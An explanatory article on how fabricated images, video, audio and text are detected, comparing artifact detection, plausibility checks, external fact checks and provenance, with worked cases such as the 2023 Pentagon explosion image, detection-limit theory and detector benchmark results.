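# Artifact detection and plausibility checking as ways to spot fabricated content

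## Four ways to check whether content is fabricated

Fabricated content is an image, video, recording or text that someone has made or altered to present something false as real. Forgers once needed darkroom or Photoshop skills, but a generator (an AI system that produces images, video, audio or text) can now do the work from a typed sentence. In *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, 210 of one month's 1,361 fact-checking articles (15%) dealt with content made or manipulated with AI. This is a recent development. In *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact-checked images and other media that ends in late 2023, AI-generated content was extremely rare until a sudden rise, and even then misleading context remained more common than altered content.

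People try to spot fabricated content in two broad ways. Some look for traces left by the generating software. Others check whether the content makes sense, agrees with known facts and has a traceable origin. The two methods often lead to different verdicts on the same item, partly because they test for different things.

### Three questions inside "is it fake?"

Someone who asks whether content is fake may want to know whether AI made or altered it, whether what it shows happened, or whether it is presented with its true date, place and description. These questions often have different answers.

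In March 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli strikes on Iran, a sharp photograph of a kneeling American pilot facing a Kuwaiti man spread widely, and some media outlets published it. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes how fact-checkers at the news agency AFP checked the photo. Detection software found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. But a video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and reports from that day described Kuwait shooting down three US warplanes by mistake. An earlier copy on Telegram was blurry but otherwise identical. Somebody had apparently used AI to sharpen a genuine picture of a real event.

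Sharpening can change what an image appears to show, though. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick also describe a picture of a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq; the original showed a far smaller fire. After federal agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, an AI-sharpened frame from a genuine video went viral. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people who saw the sharpened frame took it for a gun. PolitiFact rated as false the claim that he was holding a gun (Briceño, 2026, *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*). The sharpened frame was also missing an agent's head and hands, according to *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact.

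*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review by Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), offers a good rule for such cases. Under this rule, an item counts as synthetic only if a generative step materially changed the property in question. The picture of Pretti is therefore still decent evidence that he fell to his knees with officers beside him, but worthless as evidence of what he had in his hand.

The other two combinations appeared within days of the capture of Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro, also in January 2026. Users shared a photo of an American soldier posing with a captive who had a bag over his head, supposedly Maduro. *AI and outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture* (Chopra, 2026) reports that it was a real photo of the capture of Saddam Hussein in 2003. The photo and the event were real but the caption was false, so even a flawless detector of AI images would have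 passed it. Users also shared a picture of Maduro being led from a plane by men in fatigues. US forces had seized him and flown him to the United States, but Full Fact established that the picture was AI-generated. Genuine images show him arriving at night among people in black jackets.

People also mistake real content for fabricated content. In July 2026, Senator Mitch McConnell's office released a photo of him in a rehabilitation facility, and social media users claimed it was AI-generated or from 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no earlier copy of the photo, and several forensic experts found no sign of AI.

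In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) extend the distinction to live fraud, such as a video call from a fake chief executive. Even a perfect detector may warn too late, or warn someone who ignores it. They cite an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which failed because the person on the other end used shared knowledge to check the caller's identity, without needing to determine whether the voice was synthetic.

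### What each check takes as evidence

Artifact detection judges content by the traces left when it was made. Some of these traces are statistical. According to Jia and colleagues, early detectors looked for regularities from upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small internal image to full size, and for unusual patterns in an image's frequencies. Later detectors measured how closely a generator could reconstruct the image, on the theory that generated pictures and camera pictures reconstruct differently. Other traces are visible to anyone, like the pilot's missing fingers. Both kinds of evidence are in the file itself and bear on whether AI was involved.

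An internal plausibility check also uses only the item itself, but it tests whether what the item shows makes physical and common sense, such as whether the shadows agree or a fence could stand up. It overlaps with artifact detection, since a lamp post that passes both in front of and behind a barrier is both physically impossible and a typical generator mistake. Each check can also catch things the other misses, because a staged or generated scene with clean pixels may still make no sense, and a sensible scene may carry statistical traces. Neither helps much with real footage under a false caption, because the footage itself has nothing wrong with it.

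An external fact check compares what the content shows or says with outside records, other footage, places, dates and sources. It is the most direct way to learn whether an event happened. A provenance check looks at evidence of origin, such as a signed edit history attached to the file, a watermark like SynthID, or the earliest known copy. It can show who made an item and when it first appeared, but it cannot by itself show that the depicted event happened. Jia and colleagues point out that a valid signed record supports only the chain of custody.

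They write an item as x = (p, r, c), where p is the observable content, r is the records attached to it or recoverable from it, and c is the context available to the person checking. Artifact detection and internal plausibility checks use only p. Signed histories and watermarks are in r, while external facts and the search for the earliest copy belong to c. Two people can look at identical pixels and reasonably disagree if only one of them has r or c.

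### The Pentagon image

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside an official-looking building spread on Twitter with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 stock index fell about 0.3% and quickly recovered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). People ran all four checks on the picture, mostly in public and within hours.

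The fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon had many visible flaws. In *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*, Marcelo (2023) reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the grass and concrete faded into each other, the fence was irregular, and a black pole stuck out of the sidewalk while also forming part of the fence. In *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, Saliba (2023) noticed a streetlamp that was both in front of and behind the metal barrier. These flaws are both artifacts and failures of plausibility.

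Software did less well. Thompson (2023), in *Image Of Smoke Near Pentagon Is NOT Real Photo*, ran two virtually identical copies through one commercial detector, Hive Moderation, which scored one copy 25.7% likely to be AI-generated and the other 89.5%. Thompson took the higher score as confirmation that the image was generated and the lower as a false negative. That interpretation is generous to the tool, because someone who tested only the first copy would have been reassured, and the scores alone don't show which to believe. Siwei Lyu's forensics laboratory at SUNY Buffalo ran its own algorithm and told 9News that the picture may have come from a generative model. Such evidence can support little more than that.

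The external check was faster and more conclusive. According to the timeline in The Day's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral*, Nate Hiner, a captain who handled emergency communications for the Arlington fire department, got a first call at 10:10 a.m. Hiner had received no alert from the software that reports major dispatches, and a terminal listing every active 911 incident in Arlington showed nothing near the Pentagon. Hiner then looked on Twitter for eyewitnesses and found only the picture, which showed a building unlike any Hiner knew in Arlington. Hiner needed about five minutes to realize the reports were false, and posted a denial at 10:27 after contacting spokesmen at the Defense Department and the Pentagon's police.

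Nick Waters of Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, reached the same conclusion without visiting the site. Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Waters noted the melting fence and the absence of "other images, videos or people posting as first hand witnesses". Waters told a television station that a bomb in Washington would bring "scores and scores of pictures". This seems to be the most durable argument anybody made about the image, because it depends on how many people in Washington have phones, which a better generator does not change. A forger who made twenty matching pictures from different angles would weaken it, and it would work poorly for an explosion in an empty desert.

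Checking provenance gave the weakest answer. The Los Angeles Times traced the image's first appearance to a Facebook account that also posted material related to the QAnon conspiracy theory. In *Viral Pentagon explosion hoax took off from pro-Russian accounts*, Menn traced the earliest confirmed Twitter posting to @CBKNEWS121, an account that promoted conspiracy theories and praised Vladimir Putin. Saliba found a tweet from about 8:42 a.m., well before the rush after ten, but could not confirm that it was the original or determine who made the picture. Nobody proved how the image was made, and Renee DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, remarked that anyone with Photoshop experience could have made it. This hardly mattered, because officials with access to the dispatch records could be certain that the explosion had not happened.

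### A fact-checker's routine

Professional fact-checkers can rarely ask someone with direct knowledge of a claim, so they follow a routine. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024) describe a common version in *"Image, Tell me your story!" Predicting the original meta-context of visual misinformation*. Its five questions are whether the image was used before, who made it, and when, where and why it was made.

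To check a video, the checker first extracts still frames, because reverse image search engines take pictures. The search returns pages containing the same or similar images, and the checker looks for the oldest. Of the fact-checks that Tonglet and colleagues collected from organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan, 86% explicitly mention reverse image search. But when the researchers ran Google's version automatically, it found usable pages with a matching image for only 66.2% of the images known to have earlier copies. When a search fails, human checkers try other engines or search by keyword.

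Checkers next work out where the image was made by comparing landmarks, road signs and buildings with street-level and satellite imagery. To date it, they can use the camera's timestamp if the file still has one, but most social media platforms strip it out. They then rely on the date of the earliest copy, the angle of the sun, or historical weather records. Last, they try to reach the person who took or made the image, rather than whoever posted it with a false caption. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real fact-checks, lists direct contact with experts or people involved among its standard strategies, along with tracing a claim back to satire. The maker's motive matters because a picture that misleads many people may have been made as harmless art.

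Checking where a clip was filmed can take hours, as Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) shows. In September 2025, posts on X presented a video of a crowd of women in niqabs walking past a brick wall as a London scene, and at first glance little in the footage contradicted them. A reverse image search led to a TikTok video with a location tag for an Islamic boarding school in Temboro, on the Indonesian island of Java. The tag was only another account's claim, so the fact-checkers looked for more evidence. They found a similar compilation on Facebook with clearer buildings and asked ChatGPT for coordinates, double-checking everything because chatbots can invent answers. This gave them a match for the school's gates, but not for the street in the clip. They then listed the clip's visible features (a wall with an angled entrance, a row of trees, a tiled building with green lintels, a fairly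 straight road) and searched satellite images of Temboro until they found a street on the east side of the campus that fitted. Google Street View confirmed the match.

Some software now gathers these tools in one place, which saves much of the tedium of moving between them. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe the Verification Assistant, part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. When a user submits a web address or uploads a file, the system extracts the text, images, videos and links and sends them to several services in parallel. One compares text and images with a database of claims that fact-checkers have debunked. Another checks whether a website or account appears on lists of unreliable sources. For an image, the assistant recommends tools for reading metadata, detecting synthetic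 images, estimating location and reading signed provenance records. For a video, it offers keyframes and a deepfake detector. The assistant partly supports all four checks, but the user still has to do the comparing and judging.

There is limited evidence that the tool works. In a survey of 72 people at a fact-checkers' conference, satisfaction averaged 3.56 out of 5. During 2025, 30.82% of requests hit an error at the extraction stage because of bad addresses or pages the tool could not open. The developers also watched professionals use it, but they were studying usability, not whether people reached more correct verdicts.

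### Measuring a checker

Recall on fakes is the share of fabricated items that a checker flags as fabricated. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Both are necessary, because a checker that flags everything has perfect recall. Balanced accuracy combines them by averaging the accuracy on fabricated items and the accuracy on genuine ones:

balanced accuracy = (recall + (1 − false-alarm rate)) / 2

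A checker that always gives the same answer scores 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss, but it can score much higher on plain accuracy. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake image detectors, 79% of the images are fake, so a program that always answers "fake" is right 79% of the time. Two open-source detectors in the test behaved almost exactly like that.

Most detectors give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as fake. AUROC measures performance without a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random fabricated item a higher fake score than a random genuine one, with 50% again meaning chance. Users still need a threshold, though, and a detector with a good AUROC can perform badly at the one chosen. In *VendorBench-100*, the detector DRCT ranked fakes above genuine images better than any other open-source model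 tested, but still missed many fakes at its default setting. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues for reporting recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, because false alarms on authentic media harm platforms and recall can fall sharply when the threshold is strict.

Users most want to know how likely a flagged item is to be fabricated. None of these measures gives that figure, because it depends on how common fabrications are among the items checked. If a checker with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate examines 1,000 images, of which 50 are fabricated, it flags 45 of the fabricated images and 95 of the 950 genuine ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or about 32%, are correct, although its balanced accuracy is 90%. In general, with prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). The table applies this formula to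 a checker with 90% recall.

| Fabricated images per 1,000 | Flags that are right, 10% false alarms | Flags that are right, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 99% |
| 150 | 61% | 94% |
| 50 | 32% | 83% |
| 10 | 8% | 48% |

When one item in a hundred is fabricated, even a checker with a 1% false alarm rate is wrong about more than half the items it flags. Jia and colleagues therefore count a signal as insufficient if its false alarm rate is too high given how common they expect its target to be. Many test sets have base rates near or beyond the one in the top row. Ho and colleagues want evaluators to report the share of interventions that are correct at a stated base rate.

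The arithmetic also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across genuine images, which is probably wrong. The head of the detection company ZeroGPT told NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all make the company's tool flag a real image, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. The true figure may therefore be worse than the formula gives for the pictures people most want to check.

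What a user should do with a 32% chance that a flagged image is fake depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An editor can run a reverse image search on the 140 flagged images and skip the other 860, missing five fakes. But publishing the 140 as a list of fakes would wrongly denounce 95 genuine pictures.

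## What theory predicts as generators improve

A checker that catches 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging only 1% of genuine items would be useful even where fakes are rare. For artifact detection, whether anyone can build one depends on how much generated content differs from genuine content. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can do. The proof holds for any two kinds of content, so it covers pictures and recordings as well as text.

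### The limit on artifact detection

The limit on detection depends on the total variation distance (TV) between generated and genuine content. Suppose a rule sorts all possible images into two piles. Generated and genuine images may land in the first pile at different rates, and TV is the largest difference that any rule can produce. TV is 0 if a generator produces each image exactly as often as cameras do, and 1 if no image could come from both sources.

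A detector with a threshold is one such rule. Its first pile holds the items it flags, so the gap is its recall minus its false-alarm rate, and this cannot exceed TV. When TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of genuine images catches at most 30% of generated ones. AUROC equals the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and averaging the highest possible recall at each rate gives the limit:

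AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The table adds two other ceilings that follow from the same inequality.

| TV | Highest AUROC | Highest balanced accuracy | Highest recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 99.4% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 60% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 55% | 11% |

The last column is the most discouraging. At a TV of 0.5, a detector with a strict threshold misses about half the fakes, even with an AUROC of 87.5%. Catching 90% of them at that threshold requires a TV of at least 0.89, so real and fabricated content can overlap by at most 11%.

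These ceilings apply to an ideal detector that knows exactly how often each source produces each item. More training data and better algorithms can bring a real detector closer to the ceiling, but they can't raise it, because no classifier can recover information that the item doesn't contain (Schnell, 2026, *Who Wrote This?*).

The theorem alone doesn't show that detection gets harder over time. TV must also shrink as generators improve, which Sadasivan and colleagues say is very difficult to establish. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks to imitate an artificial language simple enough for them to calculate TV exactly, and larger networks had a smaller TV. In another, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Because there are far too many possible texts to compare directly, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and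 compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the model grew.

I would not lean heavily on the second experiment.

 

Grouping discards nearly everything that distinguishes one text from another, so the TV computed on groups can fall while the true TV stays the same. The assumption that TV falls as generators improve is also doubtful for commercial generators. A company that tunes its image model to give every face flattering light may be moving its output away from the average photograph. A forger, though, has an incentive to match real content, and Sadasivan and colleagues point out that an adversary could train a model to mimic one person or group.

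### More evidence from the same source

The limit applies to one item at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a checker often has many. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. If all its posts come from one source, the checker can judge them together, and the TV between collections approaches 1 as the number of posts grows, however small the TV is for a single post, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of posts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the single-post TV quadruples it.

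Suppose the only clue is a turn of phrase that appears in 55% of generated posts and 45% of genuine ones, so TV is 0.1. Checking one post gives an AUROC of 55%. Counting the phrase across about 80 independent posts gives 90%, and across about 270 posts gives 99%. If the phrase appeared in 52.5% of generated posts and 47.5% of genuine ones, a checker would need about 330 posts to reach an AUROC of 90%.

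Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea with a simple classifier based on word counts. It reached an AUROC of 73% when it saw one passage and 97% when it saw two from the same source. The gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent passage would lift 73% to only about 81% if the classifier's scores followed bell curves. Pairing passages creates many more training examples, which may explain some of the difference.

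The reply is strong for bots but much weaker for single images. The Pentagon picture was one image from a source that nobody could identify. Pooling also doesn't help against an account that posts two hundred genuine photos and then one fake, because the posts no longer share a source. Posts that resemble each other add less evidence than independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent samples and found that the checker needs more of them.

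However, a large image or a long recording contains a lot of evidence by itself. Chakraborty and colleagues found that existing detectors improved from an AUROC of around 50% to around 90% as passages got longer. By the same reasoning, a photograph with millions of pixels could have a TV near 1 even if no small patch of it showed that it was generated. Compression and resizing destroy some of this evidence, and no later processing can increase TV. If generators do converge on genuine content, theory therefore predicts that artifact detection will fail first on thumbnails, short clips and screenshots, though it doesn't predict when.

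### What neither result covers

Real detectors learn from examples and can fail long before they reach any theoretical limit. A detector trained on three generators may rely on traces those three share. It will then miss pictures from a fourth generator that lacks these traces, even if the total variation distance between that generator's pictures and photographs is 0.9. Benchmarks have measured large drops in performance from this kind of distribution shift. Schnell adds that genuine content has no single distribution either, since it varies with the author, the genre and the editing. A detector that separates one pair of sources well may therefore do badly on an untested pair.

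Developers can retrain a detector that has fallen behind a new generator, but retraining does not help once the distributions of real and generated content overlap.

A watermark avoids the limit because the generator's maker deliberately adds a signal. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the total variation distance between watermarked and human text can be high, which puts the AUROC ceiling close to 100%. The maker can keep this distance high even as the content becomes more realistic. This only helps with watermarked generators, and a forger can choose one that has no watermark.

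### Missing footage as evidence

An external fact check uses evidence from outside the item, so TV does not limit it. Bayesian updating is a good way to measure the check's strength. The checker multiplies the prior odds that the item is fake by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the item is fake divided by its probability if the item is real. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A flag from a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a ratio of 9.

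The lack of a second recording is much stronger evidence of fabrication for a video of a daytime explosion at a famous building than for a recording of a politician talking privately to an aide. The chance that no other footage of the explosion appears within a few hours might be 2% if the video is real and 95% if it is fake. Second recordings of private conversations are rare, so the chance that none appears might be 90% if the recording is real and 95% if it is fake. These figures are illustrative, but the contrast would remain even if they changed a lot.

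| | Explosion at a famous building | Private conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No other footage, if real | 2% | 90% |
| No other footage, if fake | 95% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio | 47.5 | 1.06 |
| Chance of a fake, starting from 50% | 98% | 51% |
| Chance of a fake, starting from 5% | 71% | 5.3% |

The absence of other footage is strong evidence in the first case and nearly worthless in the second, because more people were in a position to record the first event. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) discusses the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of this kind of reasoning, which takes the form "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Goldberg argues that such reasoning relies on newspapers, gossip and public broadcasting to spread news, rather than on any particular witness. It would therefore work badly during an internet blackout.

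The lack of other pictures also takes time to become informative. If 60% of real explosions had produced no second picture after two minutes, the ratio at that point would be only about 1.6. Traders who sold shares within minutes of seeing the Pentagon picture could not yet have learned much from the lack of others.

Missing footage is evidence against a claim only if somebody has looked for it. In 2016, a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured the incident. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed Lewandowski doing it (Rini, 2020, *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*). The campaign's argument would have been a good one if there had been no footage.

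Rini uses the case to raise a harder problem. The two videos were persuasive because nobody could have faked them overnight to fit a new accusation, and generators make that possible. This weakens the external check, but more when other footage is found than when it is missing. If forgers supplied matching footage for half of their fake explosions, missing footage would still be 25 times as likely for a fake explosion as for a real one (50% against 2%). Finding other footage, which used to be about 20 times as likely for a real explosion as for a fake one (98% against 5%), would be only about twice as likely (98% against 50%).

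Better generators therefore greatly weaken arguments from matching footage but only slightly weaken arguments from missing footage. To confirm that an event happened, a checker increasingly needs evidence that forgers can't easily produce, such as the 911 terminal that Nate Hiner consulted in Arlington. Search results are less reliable because forgers can also plant false pages.

### Plausibility checks and Hume on miracles

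The usefulness of an internal plausibility check depends on the generator. A generator that renders fences more accurately is less likely to produce one like the fence in the Pentagon picture. Suppose a careful viewer finds something senseless in 40% of generated scenes and 1% of genuine ones. Finding something senseless then has a likelihood ratio of 40 in favor of fabrication. If a new generator makes senseless scenes only 4% of the time, the ratio falls to 4. Passing the check was never strong evidence that a picture was real, and it becomes weaker as generators improve.

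A viewer's general knowledge about shadows, uniforms or which side of the road people drive on should become less useful for spotting fabrications as generators improve, because their training data contains millions of examples. Knowledge of what happened in Arlington this morning should stay useful longer because it is not in the training data, but a viewer who uses it is running an external check.

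The opposite error is to reject real events because they seem implausible. David Hume discussed this problem in 1748, in the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. His rule was to compare how improbable the event is with how improbable it is that the report is false, and to believe the report only if its falsehood would be the greater miracle. In Bayesian terms, a claim with a very low prior can remain improbable despite strong evidence.

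The rule works well for the Cottingley fairies. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle published an article vouching for photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in West Yorkshire. As Rini recounts, Doyle had sent the negatives to Kodak, whose technicians found no signs of faking but refused to certify them. Doyle also considered whether the girls had drawn the fairies on cardboard, but rejected the idea partly because an investigator who tested one girl's drawing found her fairies "entirely uninspired". Sixty years later the women admitted that they had used cardboard figures. The photographs were unaltered pictures of a staged scene, so the technicians had no alterations to find. The girl was unlikely to have hidden a talent for drawing, but that was still much more likely than the existence of fairies.

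Hume also gave an example in which the rule leads someone to reject a true report. An Indian prince who had only known a hot climate refused to believe the first reports of frost, and Hume thought he had reasoned justly.

Something similar happened in Gabon in late 2018, when President Ali Bongo appeared in a video after a stroke and months out of public view. Some opponents thought Bongo was dead and the military had faked the video to stay in power. Rini thinks this is unlikely, since Bongo later reappeared, but notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

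Plausibility checks are especially likely to flag genuine news pictures as fabricated, because journalists and social media users choose events for being surprising. If a careful viewer finds 4% of genuine news pictures implausible and also finds 4% of generated ones implausible, the check does not help tell them apart. A picture can look absurd because a generator made it or because something absurd happened, and the picture alone may not show which.

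### Recordings as a backstop to testimony

Hume wrote a century before anyone recorded a sound, when the only evidence to weigh was testimony. Rini argues that recordings have since become an "epistemic backstop" that keeps testimony honest, partly by correcting false claims. In 1974, for example, Richard Nixon's denials about Watergate collapsed when a White House tape from June 1972 showed him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. Rini thinks recordings matter even more as a deterrent, since people who know a camera may be running have a reason to speak carefully.

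Rini worries more that people will stop trusting any recording than that they will believe fakes. A politician caught on tape could call the tape a fake, and viewers would take sides along party lines. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". Rini argues that after enough such disputes, a video would have no more authority than a painting, and its reliability would depend on the reputation of whoever made it.

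Rini limits the argument mainly to public events, where people expect cameras. The likelihood ratios suggest that the danger is greater in private settings. Checkers can compare a recording of a public event with other footage, official records and witnesses' accounts. But some of Rini's best examples of correction come from private rooms with one recorder. They include Nixon's case and that of Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese finance official who resigned in 2018 after a reporter released a phone recording that supported her accusation of sexual harassment. If a similar recording appeared today from an anonymous account, the lack of other footage would barely help a checker judge whether it was real.

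Provenance could still support a private recording, though an anonymous upload lacks the kind of history the Nixon tape had. Nixon had installed the recording system and handed over the tape after a long legal fight, so it was hard to imagine that his enemies had forged it.

Rini's prediction has partly come true, as the reaction to Senator McConnell's photo showed. Recordings seem to have lost some of their authority, but unevenly. People can still use them to correct false claims when several recordings exist or when the original survives, as it did in Minneapolis.

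### How much information a video carries

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues that videos "now carry less information about the events that they depict". The argument uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals, in which a signal carries information by changing the probabilities of events. How much a video changes the probability that an event happened depends on how often such videos appear when the event did not happen.

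Suppose 1% of rumors of a certain kind are true, and half of the true ones come with a video. If one false rumor in 10,000 comes with a convincing video, then seeing a video raises the probability that the rumor is true from 1% to 98%. If cheap generators increase this to one false rumor in 100, seeing a video raises the probability only to 34%. Genuine videos also become weaker evidence, because viewers can't tell them from fakes.

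The arithmetic seems right to me-

 but it describes an average over all videos of a kind. A viewer who knows that a news agency filmed the event, or who finds five other angles, is no longer relying on the average. The loss falls mainly on videos that arrive with no source and no corroboration.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga give Fallis a different answer in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022). They compare photography and video to animal signals, which stay reliable despite cheats. Harmless milk snakes copy the stripes of venomous coral snakes, for example, and the stripes still deter predators. Biologists say a signal can stay reliable because sender and receiver want the same outcome, because faking it is physically hard or takes a lot of resources, or because others punish cheats. A signal can survive even when most instances are fake, if responding to a fake does little harm and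 ignoring a real one does a lot. Pollinators may keep visiting flowers even when many have no pollen.

The comparison shows which protections generators remove. Video used to be hard to fake, and now anyone can do it cheaply. Shared interests and punishment still discourage fakes, but they constrain some sources much more than others. A news agency that publishes a fake loses customers, while an anonymous account loses very little. In the pollinator model, receivers stop responding to a signal once the harm from its errors outweighs the benefit from its successes, and believing a false report of an explosion can do a lot of harm.

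Habgood-Coote objects to a premise Rini's argument depends on, that watching a video was ever like seeing the event for oneself. On this view, people who learned something from a recording were always relying on a social practice in which photographers, editors and publishers followed norms and punished those who broke them. Fakes weaken this practice, but they don't change what kind of evidence a recording is.

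The history supports Habgood-Coote. After the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of "spirits" made by multiple exposure, the *New York World* asked in 1869 who could trust a photograph again. In 1871 Eugène Appert photographed actors, pasted the heads of Paris Communards onto them, and sold the results as pictures of real atrocities. American newspapers routinely altered photographs in the 1880s and 1890s. This changed because press photographers adopted a new professional identity, not because of a detector. They began to present themselves as committed to the truth, and "faker" became an insult.

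Habgood-Coote describes most deepfakes as unconvincing, citing a 2022 video of Volodymyr Zelensky in which his head sat off-center on his neck. Good ones, Habgood-Coote says, require skill, large image sets and considerable computing power. This was a fair description then, but a typed sentence is now enough to produce a convincing picture. The argument about social norms doesn't depend on this point. Habgood-Coote also concludes that fakes lower the value of recordings only by degree. That may be true, but a fall from 98% to 34% is also a matter of degree, and it would change what a sensible viewer should believe.

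American newspapers also needed decades to establish a norm against faking, and the norm worked because editors knew their photographers and could stop hiring them. Nobody has that kind of power over an account like the one that first posted the Pentagon picture.

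## Benchmark tests of artifact detectors on images, video and audio

Artifact detectors look for traces of the software that made a file. They often score above 90% on test sets their developers chose, but many do little better than chance on recent fakes. Retraining can help if a detector has only learned from old fakes, but not if the traces it looks for no longer exist.

### How detectors work

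Most detectors are classifiers. Developers train a neural network on genuine and generated examples to give the generated ones higher scores, then use it to score new items. The network learns whatever separates the two collections, which may be a trace of the generator or something irrelevant, such as the length of the clips.

Reconstruction tests use an image generator to check whether a picture is generated. Diffusion models, which include many recent image generators, make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The test uses such a model to turn an image back into noise, regenerates the image and measures how much it has changed. A generated picture should change less than a photograph, which contains detail that the generator would not produce. The test should work best when its model resembles the one that made the fake.

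Other detectors start from a general pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and turns any image into a long list of numbers. Developers leave CLIP unchanged and train only a simple classifier on those numbers, often one that computes a weighted sum. Because this classifier has few settings to adjust, it is less able to memorize quirks of the fakes it was trained on.

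The newest detectors are multimodal models tuned to name flaws. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Meta. Its prompt directs it to look for unlikely content, a waxy style and local defects, so it combines artifact detection with an internal plausibility check. In one case it correctly pointed to garbled writing on a scroll.

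The explanations are less reliable than that example suggests. Yang and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if at least one of its reasons was valid. Even by this lenient rule, more than 10% of explanations for videos were wrong, against fewer than 5% for images. The model usually erred by citing flaws that were not there. It judged one picture of a mosque to be AI-generated partly because the building showed no wear. Its verdicts also got worse when it had to write out its analysis first, with the share of its flags that were right falling from 89% to between 64% and 75%.

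### Fakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains items that people flagged as suspicious during 2024, whereas most benchmarks contain fakes that researchers made for them. Most of the items came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site popular with journalists, or from posts on X that other users had marked as possibly manipulated. The collection includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

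The researchers ran three open-source detectors for each medium. The nine detectors had AUROCs of 87% to 100% on the test sets in their original papers, but 43% to 63% on the 2024 items. The paper reports average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the fall calculated from its listed video scores is about 41%. An AUROC of 50% is chance, so most of the detectors had lost nearly all their ability to tell fabricated items from real ones.

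Commercial tools did better. The best one for each medium reached 78% accuracy on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The image tool missed 29% of the fakes but was almost always right when it flagged an image as fake.

Chandra and colleagues compare these scores with the accuracy of 90% or more that they expect of trained analysts. They base that estimate on their own labelers, who disagreed less than 10% of the time. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because two labelers can agree and both be wrong.

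How items were chosen and labeled also makes the test harder in some ways and easier in others. People tended to submit items they could not judge, which makes the collection harder than a random sample of fakes. Labelers looked for an item's original source and for visible flaws, and left out anything they could not settle. This makes the collection easier, because a flawless fake with no known source would have been left out. Labelers marked audio without a known source as fake only if at least two commercial detectors had flagged it, so the audio score for commercial detectors is probably too high.

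Background music lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18% and made them miss many more fakes. A forger can easily exploit this weakness by adding a soundtrack. Video detectors did much worse when a clip mixed real and altered faces.

### Images from 291 generators

In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 versions of 16 detectors, as their developers had released them, on images from 12 datasets and 291 generators. The best detector, Community Forensics, averaged 75.0% accuracy, and the worst averaged 37.5%. Several of the researchers work at Scam.ai, a detection vendor.

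Average scores are a poor guide to how well a detector will work for a user. The detector SAFE scored almost 100% on one dataset and 3% on another. Detector rankings on different datasets had a median correlation of 0.52, and the correlation was 0.01 for one pair of datasets. Choosing a detector because it ranked first on a benchmark can therefore be little better than choosing at random.

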